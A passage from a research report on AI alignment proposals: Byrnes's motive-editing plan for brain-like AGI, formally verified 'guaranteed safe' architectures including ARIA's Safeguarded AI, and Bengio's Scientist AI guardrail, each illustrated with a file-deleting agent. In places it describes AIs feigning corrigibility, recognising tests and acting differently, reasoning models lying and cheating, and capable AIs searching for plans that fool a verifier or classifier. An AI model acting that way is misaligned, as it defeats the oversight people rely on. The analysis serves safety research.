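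Designers have less room for error when choosing the concept. If they look for the activity that occurs when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they might find the concept of a person saying those words rather than the concept of flourishing. Byrnes proposes checking candidates by studying when the activity occurs and what it connects to. In language models, researchers can already find and swap some simple concepts, such as animals, though not reliably.

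Some motives are harder to locate than others. Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because an AGI can observe examples of it in other people. To find "I am being corrigible and helpful", designers would need to identify times when the AGI is sincerely helpful, but its actions look the same if it is only pretending.

The edited values also have to survive further learning. An AGI that gave no value to charging its battery might not charge it unless it worked out each time why charging mattered. Byrnes suggests letting useful steps acquire some valence from the goals they serve, but the AGI might then come to value these steps for their own sake. New knowledge could also split the original concept. The AGI might decide that people who had radically changed themselves with technology no longer counted as human, and try to prevent such changes. Byrnes admits that designers would have no control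 over how it settled such questions. By 2025 this conflict with continual learning was among his main concerns about the plan.

He is less worried that the AGI would deceive itself. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that choice by their present values. One reader, commenting on *Plan for mediocre alignment*, answered that people make this mistake all the time. If someone's idea of the moon is only a white circle overhead, the paper will satisfy them, and they will resist correction because of their present values. If the file agent's concept of helping colleagues consisted mostly of receiving thanks, it would likewise have no reason to welcome an edit that made thanks worthless to it.

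A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* raised a problem similar to the file agent's unstoppable script. An AI that prefers not to commit murder itself may still build a successor without that preference, whereas an AI that wants more people to survive will build a successor that wants this too. Byrnes replied that some safer preferences could also carry over to successors, such as wanting people to keep control at all times instead of only at the end. Designers using his plan would still have to find such a preference among the AGI's learned concepts.

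### Reading plans and motives

The editing plan is the simplest version of what Byrnes calls "controlled AGI", in which designers choose a motive and build the AGI to have it. After making the edit, the designers hope that it works. In a more cautious version, they would check the AGI's plans or motives before letting it act, which would require being able to read them.

Byrnes supports research on interpreting networks but thinks it can't provide safety on its own. Some learned knowledge may be hard to explain, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if researchers could explain any single entry in the world model, they would have millions to examine. The AGI would also keep changing as it learned, so they would have to stop it repeatedly and start again, while less careful competitors let theirs run.

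This objection applies most strongly to complete inspection. The file agent's operators could still catch some bad plans by reading only its plans for deletion. But Byrnes's argument implies that the share of plans they could check would shrink as the agent learned more and acted faster.

### What a language model can stand in for

A pretrained language model could replace much of the learning subsystem, and it probably already represents human flourishing in some form. But even Gemma's preference vector was not a separate value function that designers could edit cleanly. For Byrnes's editing plan to work, designers would therefore have to add one that controls what the model does.

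*Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, an online proposal, sketches such a design. The language model acts as the thought generator and writes several thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra output layers act as the assessors and score each thought for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A hand-written function combines the scores into a total. The system adds the highest-scoring thought to the model's context if its total is positive. If the total is very high and the thought proposes an action, the system takes that action.

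People could read and change the combining function, and a change would affect behaviour immediately. But even with perfect assessors, the function could select only from the thoughts that the model produced. If the file agent's model suggests archiving one time in ten, a batch of five independent thoughts will include that option only 41% of the time, and a batch of twenty 88% of the time.

The proposal would train the heads on labels from other AI systems. A labelling model can judge whether a thought is honest, which brainstem-like code could not do. This gives the steering part indirect access to learned concepts, but the heads would inherit the labelling model's mistakes. The design also has no steering circuits that observe the results of actions and correct the assessors while the system runs. For example, a colleague's complaint about a lost file would enter the model's context but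 would not change the heads.

Training would begin early in pretraining because, according to the proposal, later fine-tuning can't confine a model to one robust pattern of behaviour. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, show that existing fine-tuning often fails to do this, but not that starting earlier would succeed. The design was only a sketch, and the next step was to write a program to generate training data. Developers have already built and tested some parts of the design, including reward models that rank a language model's answers.

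Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes who previously built computer models of decision-making in the brain, sees a simpler opportunity. In 2023 he described several ways a system can steer itself. A critic used only in training produces something like habits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, also uses its value estimates when searching for a move. People can go further by adopting an explicit goal, such as buying a snack, and breaking it into smaller ones. Herd argued that language-model agents already do a basic version of this when a program prompts them to plan for a stated goal.

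Herd expected developers to add stronger steering because it would make these agents more capable, and he warned that it would also make them more dangerous. But designers could then concentrate on aligning the steering part, which he thought would be easier than aligning the whole system. For example, they could write a top-level goal of corrigibility in plain language. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), where "taxes" means the added burden of making a system safe, he also singled out Byrnes's editing plan as unusually specific and practical.

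Herd's argument works best if the written goal controls the agent, but behavior a language model learned in training can prevent that. Herd also left open whether values stored across a network would stay stable as the network kept learning.

### Does success with language models carry over?

Byrnes doesn't think the good behaviour of language models is much evidence about brain-like AGI, because the two get their abilities in different ways. Pretraining makes a network reproduce what it has observed in text, but people don't automatically copy what they observe. Somebody who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns how to get some, but joins the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. Byrnes attributes these desires ultimately to the brain's reward function.

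He illustrates the importance of imitation using the example of a hard mathematical proof, with partly invented numbers. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10^−50. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Later training still matters, because the remaining 5% turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

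Byrnes argues that a model that imitates human text tends to be kind without a hidden plan, because kind behaviour in that text usually isn't a cover for treachery. A brain-like AGI would not start with this tendency. It would learn about people as it learned about anything else in its environment, and whether it cared about them would depend on its reward function.

A classifier trained on good and bad behaviour might fail as that reward function, even though developers use such classifiers for language models. Byrnes thinks they work for language models because the training is mild and mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining has already produced. If the training pushes too hard, a model may find answers that fool the classifier but are useless, such as one word repeated endlessly. A brain-like AGI would need strong reinforcement learning to become capable at all, and it might then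 find a competent plan that fools the classifier and carry it out.

His critics doubt the two kinds of system are so separate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that training on human feedback, methods for reading networks and methods for controlling untrusted AI should transfer to systems like MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. He expects developers to use language models as components of such systems, which would make the transition gradual. A reader of Byrnes's call for reward function design argued that pretraining gives a model many potential behaviours, and that reinforcement learning does most of the selecting of good ones. On that view, language models need better reward functions too.

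Byrnes accepts part of this. In a 2023 reply to a comment, he wrote that his editing plan could become directly relevant if developers built reinforcement-learning agents out of language models. By 2025 he thought that training models to succeed at tasks by any available means had already weakened the benefits of imitation. He cited reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Greenblatt's prediction and Byrnes's concern therefore both apply to language models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

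Experiments on those systems could test whether particular methods still work as the reinforcement learning becomes stronger, but they couldn't test Byrnes's social-instincts plan, because nobody has written the reward function it needs. At the end of 2025 he was still aiming to write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and to work out which parts researchers could test in advance.

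## What do formally verified safety architectures need?

A formally verified architecture checks what an AI proposes to do and blocks anything that cannot be shown to be safe, whereas Byrnes's plans try to give the AI good motives. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this approach. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

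They want powerful AI systems to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think tests alone can't show that a system meets such standards, because testers may miss a failure, conditions may change after the tests, and an AI may recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

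### Three parts outside the AI

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI: a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the file agent proposes to delete 300 apparent duplicates. The specification allows a plan if the chance of depriving someone of a file they need is at most 1%. The world model covers what each command does, how the backups work and which files people are likely to need. If the verifier can show that the chance is at most 0.4%, the plan goes ahead. If it can only show that the chance is below 3%, or can't establish any limit, the system blocks the plan.

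Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could enforce a rule against deleting anything in the legal folder, but it couldn't check whether deleting another folder would harm anybody.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI itself to remain opaque, however developers built it, because people need to inspect only the world model, which is outside the AI. The approach therefore avoids the main difficulty of the earlier proposals, which is finding a utility function or a planner in a pretrained network. The added parts control the AI's behaviour as long as no action can bypass the verifier. The AI can also write the safety proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people need to trust only the checker.

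Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that a readable world model will often be easier to build than a readable policy. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a policy for playing well. They add that we can only learn from experience which is easier in a given domain.

An opaque AI is still a problem if it searches for plans that the world model misjudges. Suppose the verifier approves every safe plan and, because of errors in the world model, 1% of harmful ones. If one in ten proposed plans is harmful, about 0.1% of the approved plans are harmful. If the AI proposes 999 harmful plans for every safe one, that share rises to about 91%. A verifier that is adequate for a well-meaning AI can therefore be nearly useless against a hostile one.

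### How good must the world model be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if developers succeeded in building them. The file-agent examples in the table are this report's own.

| Level | World model | Example for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Testing the agent on old folders |
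| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the drive's next state |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously enough | A network that proposes ways files get lost, compared with the IT team's own account |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A program describing the drive and office routines, checked by IT and finance staff |
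| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the disks and servers derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A guarantee that holds whatever the drive contains and whatever colleagues do |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that omits detail but includes a counterpart to everything the real system can do, so a proof that nothing harmful can happen in the model also covers the real system. Physics alone is not enough for such a proof. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. A single system can also combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

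The paper includes a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose someone has proved that a policy meets a specification for n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

P(the specification holds in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If the file agent carries out 10,000 commands and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99%. If ε is one in ten thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37%. For a 99% guarantee over a million commands, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

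This is a lower bound, and many errors would do no harm. But the proof cannot establish ε, which has to come from evidence about the world. To show by testing alone that the error rate is at most one in a million, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million independent steps without an error. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the agent will take. The safety argument would then depend on the kind of testing that formal proof was supposed to improve on.

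Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and watching for signs that the world model is wrong. If ε is one in ten thousand per command, the guarantee for a period of 100 commands is 99%. Over a hundred such periods in a row, it falls to 37%, unless the checks catch errors before they cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a trustworthy backup controller, because switching off a system such as a self-driving car can be dangerous.

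### Can a language model write the world model?

Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs that people could read. This approach could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited the programs. Most experiments so far have used games, where the true rules are available for comparison.

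An early example is WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis tested in simple grid-based games (*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, 2024). GPT-4 wrote a Python program that predicted the next state and the reward for each action, and an ordinary planning algorithm used the program to choose actions. Whenever the program contradicted an observation, the system showed GPT-4 the failed prediction and asked for a correction. Another algorithm chose which draft to revise next, weighing how many observations each draft fitted against how often it had already been revised.

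In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent built a usable world model from its first 50 actions, and the program also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn the two-box version. An agent that used the language model to choose its moves directly solved only 15% of the basic levels. Sokoban dates from 1982, so GPT-4's training data probably included material about it, but that knowledge evidently helped more with writing the rules than with playing. The method assumed that the agent could see everything relevant and that each action had only one possible result. Tang and colleagues later extended their experiments to task planning.

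WorldCoder is also biased toward world models in which the agent can reach its goal. This encourages exploration, but it is the wrong bias for a safety check. If the file agent's observations don't show whether it can recover deleted files, an optimistic program might treat them as recoverable. Guaranteed safe AI, by definition, requires a world model that errs on the side of including harmful possibilities.

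Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, moved on to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of asking for one large program, they had a language model write hundreds of small ones, each describing a single regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. They combined the predictions as

p(next state | history) ∝ Π p_i(next state | history)^θ_i, multiplied over programs i

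Here p_i is the prediction of program i, and θ_i is a weight fitted to the observations. The system discards programs with very low weights, so it can drop a mistaken rule without rewriting the rest.

PoE-World started from less than a minute of recorded play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it produced a world model of more than 4,000 lines of code, and the planner using it was the only one tested that collected the key, both in the original level and in a rearranged one. WorldCoder's program for the same game had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and included bullets that the game doesn't have. In Pong, however, a standard reinforcement-learning agent trained for 20 million steps did far better than PoE-World's planner.

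On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World still predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts, but in only two without a set of learned constraints that ruled out physically impossible scenes. Removing those constraints barely changed prediction accuracy. In a safety check, though, a constraint that wrongly ruled out a real possibility would hide it from the verifier.

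PoE-World also received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. The researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so the experiment didn't show that a language model can work out for itself which objects a world model should contain.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the approach on ten two-player games. They invented four of the games, so the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have read about them. For each game, Gemini received the written rules and records of five matches, then wrote a program. The system turned every recorded move into automatic tests of the program's predictions and returned the error messages to Gemini until all the tests passed or the budget ran out.

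Gemini learned correct programs for the five games without hidden information. The other five include games with hidden cards, where a player must also guess what it cannot see. Gemini wrote a second program to generate histories consistent with what the player had observed. The table shows how often the programs passed tests on moves from 100 further games.

| Game | Tests of the rules passed | Tests of the inferred history passed | Calls to Gemini |
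|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98% | 94% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues think gin rummy's complicated, multi-stage scoring procedure is hard to reproduce from a few games. Even so, a tree search using the programs matched or beat Gemini playing directly in nine of the ten games, including gin rummy. But Gemini played gin rummy very poorly and often forfeited by failing to give a valid move, so success against it is weak evidence that a world model is accurate.

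In these tests, the records revealed the hidden cards after each game. The researchers also tried a harder version in which the cards stayed hidden. The inference program for Bargaining still passed every test on the original records, but it passed only 67% of the tests on new games. The file agent's situation is more like the harder version, because its logs never show which deleted files somebody would have needed.

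More recent work covers a wider range of environments. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes language models that write websites as finite-state machines, in which a program can check every transition. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses one program per Atari game, runs it several steps ahead and compares the predicted picture with the real game pixel by pixel. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller models to write such programs for games. Pretrained models can write executable world models for games and some software, but an office has no complete rulebook to give them and no emulator to check their programs against.

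### A program can pass its tests and still be unsafe

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examined the test that Lehrach and colleagues used to accept programs. It reproduced their results on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, then used a game with a rule that rarely applies. It found that accuracy on randomly chosen moves does not guarantee that a program is good enough for playing the game.

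Suppose the shared drive permanently erases any file deleted during a backup, and one deletion in a thousand happens then. A program without this rule predicts 99.9% of random deletions correctly, and a test of 500 such deletions has a 61% chance of never involving the rule. But an agent that tidies at night, when the backups run, may encounter it constantly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety.

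A formal check can find some errors that random tests miss. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a language model write its world model as a program in a language designed for probabilistic model checkers. These tools can examine the possible courses of events in the program and return a counterexample if one violates the specification. The language model would then revise the program. The paper presents a research vision and reports no experiments.

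However, a model checker examines only the program, not the building it describes. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot discovers a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The robot could hit a forklift even if every proof about the program were correct. Delgrange therefore wants the system to estimate how reliable its model is in each area and to treat unfamiliar routes as uncertified.

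### The specification brings back the opaque model

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier would need a specification that defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. The lowest levels are no specification, the intuitions of human judges, and a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Above these are formal rules for a few simple properties. At level 4, the top layer of the specification is written in formal logic, but some of its terms are neural networks that have learned human concepts. Higher levels replace these networks with parts that people have audited or written by hand, and level 7 would capture everything people might want in every context.

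A safety specification can be easier to write than a full utility function because it only has to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that the specification be one a system can satisfy completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. The file agent, for example, gains nothing from reducing a permitted 0.4% risk to 0.3%. But if the agent's own task rewards it for deleting more files, it will tend to propose plans close to the permitted limit, where small errors in the specification matter most.

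Terms such as "harm" or "a file somebody needs" are hard to define formally. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on causation, but people disagree about borderline cases and the definitions need a very detailed world model. Another option is to require that an AI never do anything it believes to be harmful. Checking this would mean reliably extracting the AI's beliefs, which current tools for reading networks cannot do.

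Level 4 seems the most practical way to cover broad harms, since a language model can judge whether a file looks important. The specification might then read

P(the plan makes at least one file f unrecoverable for which needed(f) is true) ≤ 1%

where needed(f) is the language model's judgment. Suppose a folder contains 20 files that people need, and the model recognises each with 95% probability. If its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one. The verifier could then correctly prove that a plan meets the specification although the plan destroys a needed file. The opaque network no longer chooses the actions, but it decides what counts as harm, so the guarantee depends on it again.

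Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so when a capable AI optimises against it. They also note that learning a specification from human behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as inverse reinforcement learning. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

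Sometimes a specification for the whole system can avoid the difficult concept. Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. For the file agent, they could require that anyone can restore any file within 90 days of its deletion. A verifier could check this against a model of the backup system without knowing who needs which files. The rule would prevent most of the harm from hasty deletions, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

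### Can anyone guarantee safety in the open world?

Critics such as Dickson (2024) doubt that formal guarantees can cover the open world, because a proof applies to a model and nobody can prove that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model, regulators and the public can at least see those assumptions and challenge them.

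This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show how to get them right. Engineers could assume a 2% chance that the file agent will cause a kind of loss they haven't thought of, but they can't calculate from within the model whether the correct figure is 2% or 20%. A precise final number may also make people more confident than its weakest assumption justifies.

A second objection is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the AI systems they most fear would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a machine can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate world model must be possible. But a dangerous AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can adjust when something goes wrong, whereas a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect in advance. The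 AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot read, but this architecture relies on a model they can trust.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable. They suggest describing the set of actions each person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe whichever actions people take. This preserves the guarantee but may make the AI useless. If the set allows any colleague to need any file at any time, the verifier will reject every permanent deletion. If engineers narrow the set, they again rely on an assumption about people that could be false.

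*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds that no finite verifier can recognise every safe case if cases can be arbitrarily complex, however much computing power it has. The architecture can stay safe despite this limit by rejecting any plan it cannot verify. But it will then reject some safe plans, and whoever proposed them may have to submit simpler ones.

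Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. One proposed answer is to verify every layer, starting with sensors and chips. This would be laborious, since proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software currently takes a great deal of specialised work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

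Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrower goals, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. In these cases, the specification covers a small set of events, and much of the relevant world is machinery that engineers designed.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the paper's joint lead author, was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, had three parts: mathematical tools for building and checking models, machine-learning systems trained to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. Its wider aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful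 AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the main stage of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the abilities needed without a dedicated team, and thought ARIA would more likely than not have funded none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

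Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would also use the tools to train their models. A program can pass a few tests by handling only those cases, but a proof has to cover every case the specification describes. A training signal based on proofs is therefore harder to exploit, although a program can still meet a badly written specification in an unwanted way.

ARIA later also changed the applications, cancelling a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moving its main focus to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved the idea that companies might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

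The new programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using many AI agents to produce formally verified software, hardware and other systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

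This narrower goal has good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme that used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed to prove such systems correct has grown steeply with their size, and Ammann expects AI to reduce it. ARIA chose cybersecurity mainly because the need is urgent and results come quickly. The relevant world is also mostly software, so engineers have much less to model than they would for an AI acting freely in society.

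Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. One kind of specification she describes would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, so, like an impact measure, it would need a baseline. She also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. Those would still have to be trusted if pretrained models supplied the proofs.

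### Have language models learned what good is?

Dalrymple has since come to believe that language models have learned what good is. If so, designers could ask a model whether a plan would be good for the people it affects, instead of defining harm in logic, which has proved the hardest part of the architecture to write. This is plausible for ordinary cases, since a pretrained model was trained on a vast amount of human moral judgment and can apply it to situations that no rulebook covers.

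But a model can correctly predict what people consider good without acting on it. Experiments by Gilg, Khan and their colleagues showed that a model's apparent preferences can also change with the role it plays and the form of the question. A gatekeeper needs judgment that doesn't shift in these ways and stays accurate when another AI is searching for plans the gatekeeper will approve.

Asking a language model to judge each plan would also give up most of what formal verification is meant to add. Dalrymple and colleagues rate a rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI as a level 2 specification on their scale. This approach might work well in practice, but the evidence would have to come from testing the model, and nobody could prove that the model would judge a new kind of plan correctly.

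Ammann's thesis is more cautious. It assumes that AI agents can do much of the work of formal verification without people having to trust them blindly, but it leaves open whether current alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

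## What does a Bayesian guardrail such as Scientist AI need?

A Bayesian guardrail blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The estimate is an average over many theories of how the world works, weighted by how plausible they are. A guaranteed safe system, by contrast, blocks any action that its verifier cannot show to be safe enough. The most developed proposal for a Bayesian guardrail is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build.

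### A world model and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, a wide range of possible actions, and goals (preferences for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. It outputs only probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) bases the design on the idea that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring any outcome.

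The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories τ that could explain the observed data D. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language, and has the weight

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(τ) is the theory's weight before any data, which halves with every extra bit needed to state it, so a theory that takes ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The resulting distribution over theories is the posterior. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over it:

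P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(τ | D) · P(Y | X, τ), summed over theories τ

For a guardrail, X describes the situation and the proposed action, and Y is the event that the action does harm.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because they think that describing how the world works, like writing down the rules of a board game, is much simpler than answering questions about it. They therefore plan to learn theories from real data, use them to generate as many artificial examples as their computers allow, and train the inference machine on those examples. The trained machine can then estimate the average over theories without recomputing it for every question, which would take far too long.

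The proposal requires an explicit world model made of theories that people can read, but the inference machine, a network that they can't read, vetoes actions without consulting those theories directly. If engineers correct a false theory, the inference machine keeps giving its old answers until somebody retrains it, just as a chatbot trained on a faulty reward model keeps its old behavior until it is retrained.

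### An unlikely theory with most of the risk

Suppose the file agent proposes to delete its folder of apparent duplicates, and the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.01. The world model contains three theories about the folder.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies that nobody opens | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Exact copies that some spreadsheets link to | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
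| Different versions with the same names | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The average is about 0.033, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put the risk at 0.001 and allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a common result of ordinary training, which lets a network assign all the probability to one of several good explanations.

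About 90% of the estimated risk comes from the theory that the files are different versions. If the approximation drops that theory and rescales the other two, the average falls to about 0.003 and the deletion goes ahead. The approximation must therefore keep the theory, but the weights don't have to be very accurate. The theory's weight could shrink from 5% to just over 1% and the guardrail would still block the deletion.

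### Generative flow networks

No computer can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose to sample them with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, choosing each piece at random with learned probabilities. Its training aims to make each finished object appear in proportion to a reward. Here the object is a theory, and its reward is R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D | τ). If each theory can be built in only one order, a standard training rule called trajectory balance minimises

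( log Z + log q(τ) − log R(τ) )²

where q(τ) is the probability that the network generates τ and Z is a learned constant. When this loss is zero for every theory, q(τ) = R(τ)/Z, which is the posterior. An ordinary reinforcement learner with the same reward would learn to produce the exact-copies theory every time. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce the three theories in 70%, 25% and 5% of cases. The reward measures how well a theory explains fixed data, so it doesn't depend on what happens in the office afterwards.

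This training problem has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect the network to get closer to it with more computation. Since the world model can generate unlimited training examples, they think the accuracy of the inference machine depends only on computing power. They hope this will reverse the trend they see today of more powerful systems becoming more prone to deception.

However, the network converges to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no evidence that the files differ, more computation won't give that theory more weight. The convergence result also gives no figure for how much computation is enough. Training can apply the formula only to theories that come up during training, so the average loss may be close to zero even if the network has never generated the theory that the files differ. Even with a perfect posterior, the guardrail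 could miss a theory if it drew only a few from it. Twenty random draws would miss a theory with a weight of 5% about 36% of the time.

The errors may also be biased in a dangerous direction. Bengio and colleagues explain that the system will tend to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, because an approximate calculation misses some of the data that such theories explain. They see an advantage in this, since it favours theories that are usable in practice. But an account of how a deletion could go wrong is often more detailed than one in which nothing happens, so a guardrail may underrate the theories it most needs.

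In 2025 they also acknowledged that researchers had used these methods only for short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

### Bounds from cautious theories

An average can understate the risk even without approximation error, because the true theory may have a low weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates at least as high as the true risk. If one of the theories is true, though we don't know which, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the true theory's estimate. But following the highest estimate would mean rejecting an action whenever any theory predicted harm, however implausible that theory was. Their bounds therefore take plausibility into account.

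The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable set of distinct theories that includes the true one, τ*, with a prior weight above zero. After enough observations,

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

where x is the situation and proposed action, and τ̃ is the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Those products are in the last column of the table, so τ̃ is the different-versions theory and the estimate is 0.6. The proof shows that some number of observations is enough, but doesn't give the number.

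An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations aren't independent, and the second bound doesn't assume they are. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk under any theory kept.

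With α = 0.04, the guardrail keeps all three theories about the folder and estimates the risk at 0.6. With α = 0.1, it discards the different-versions theory, and the estimate falls to 0.01. That doesn't exceed the threshold, so the deletion goes ahead.

The right α depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that weight is one in a million, 95% confidence requires an α below one in 20 million. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a theory with that weight is only 20 bits long, and a realistic theory of an office would be far longer. α would then have to be so small that almost any theory could block an action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

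### The exploding bandit

They tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. Each arm has ten known features, either present or absent, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the average payout. There are 1,024 possible strings, and the agent learns about them from each payout. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

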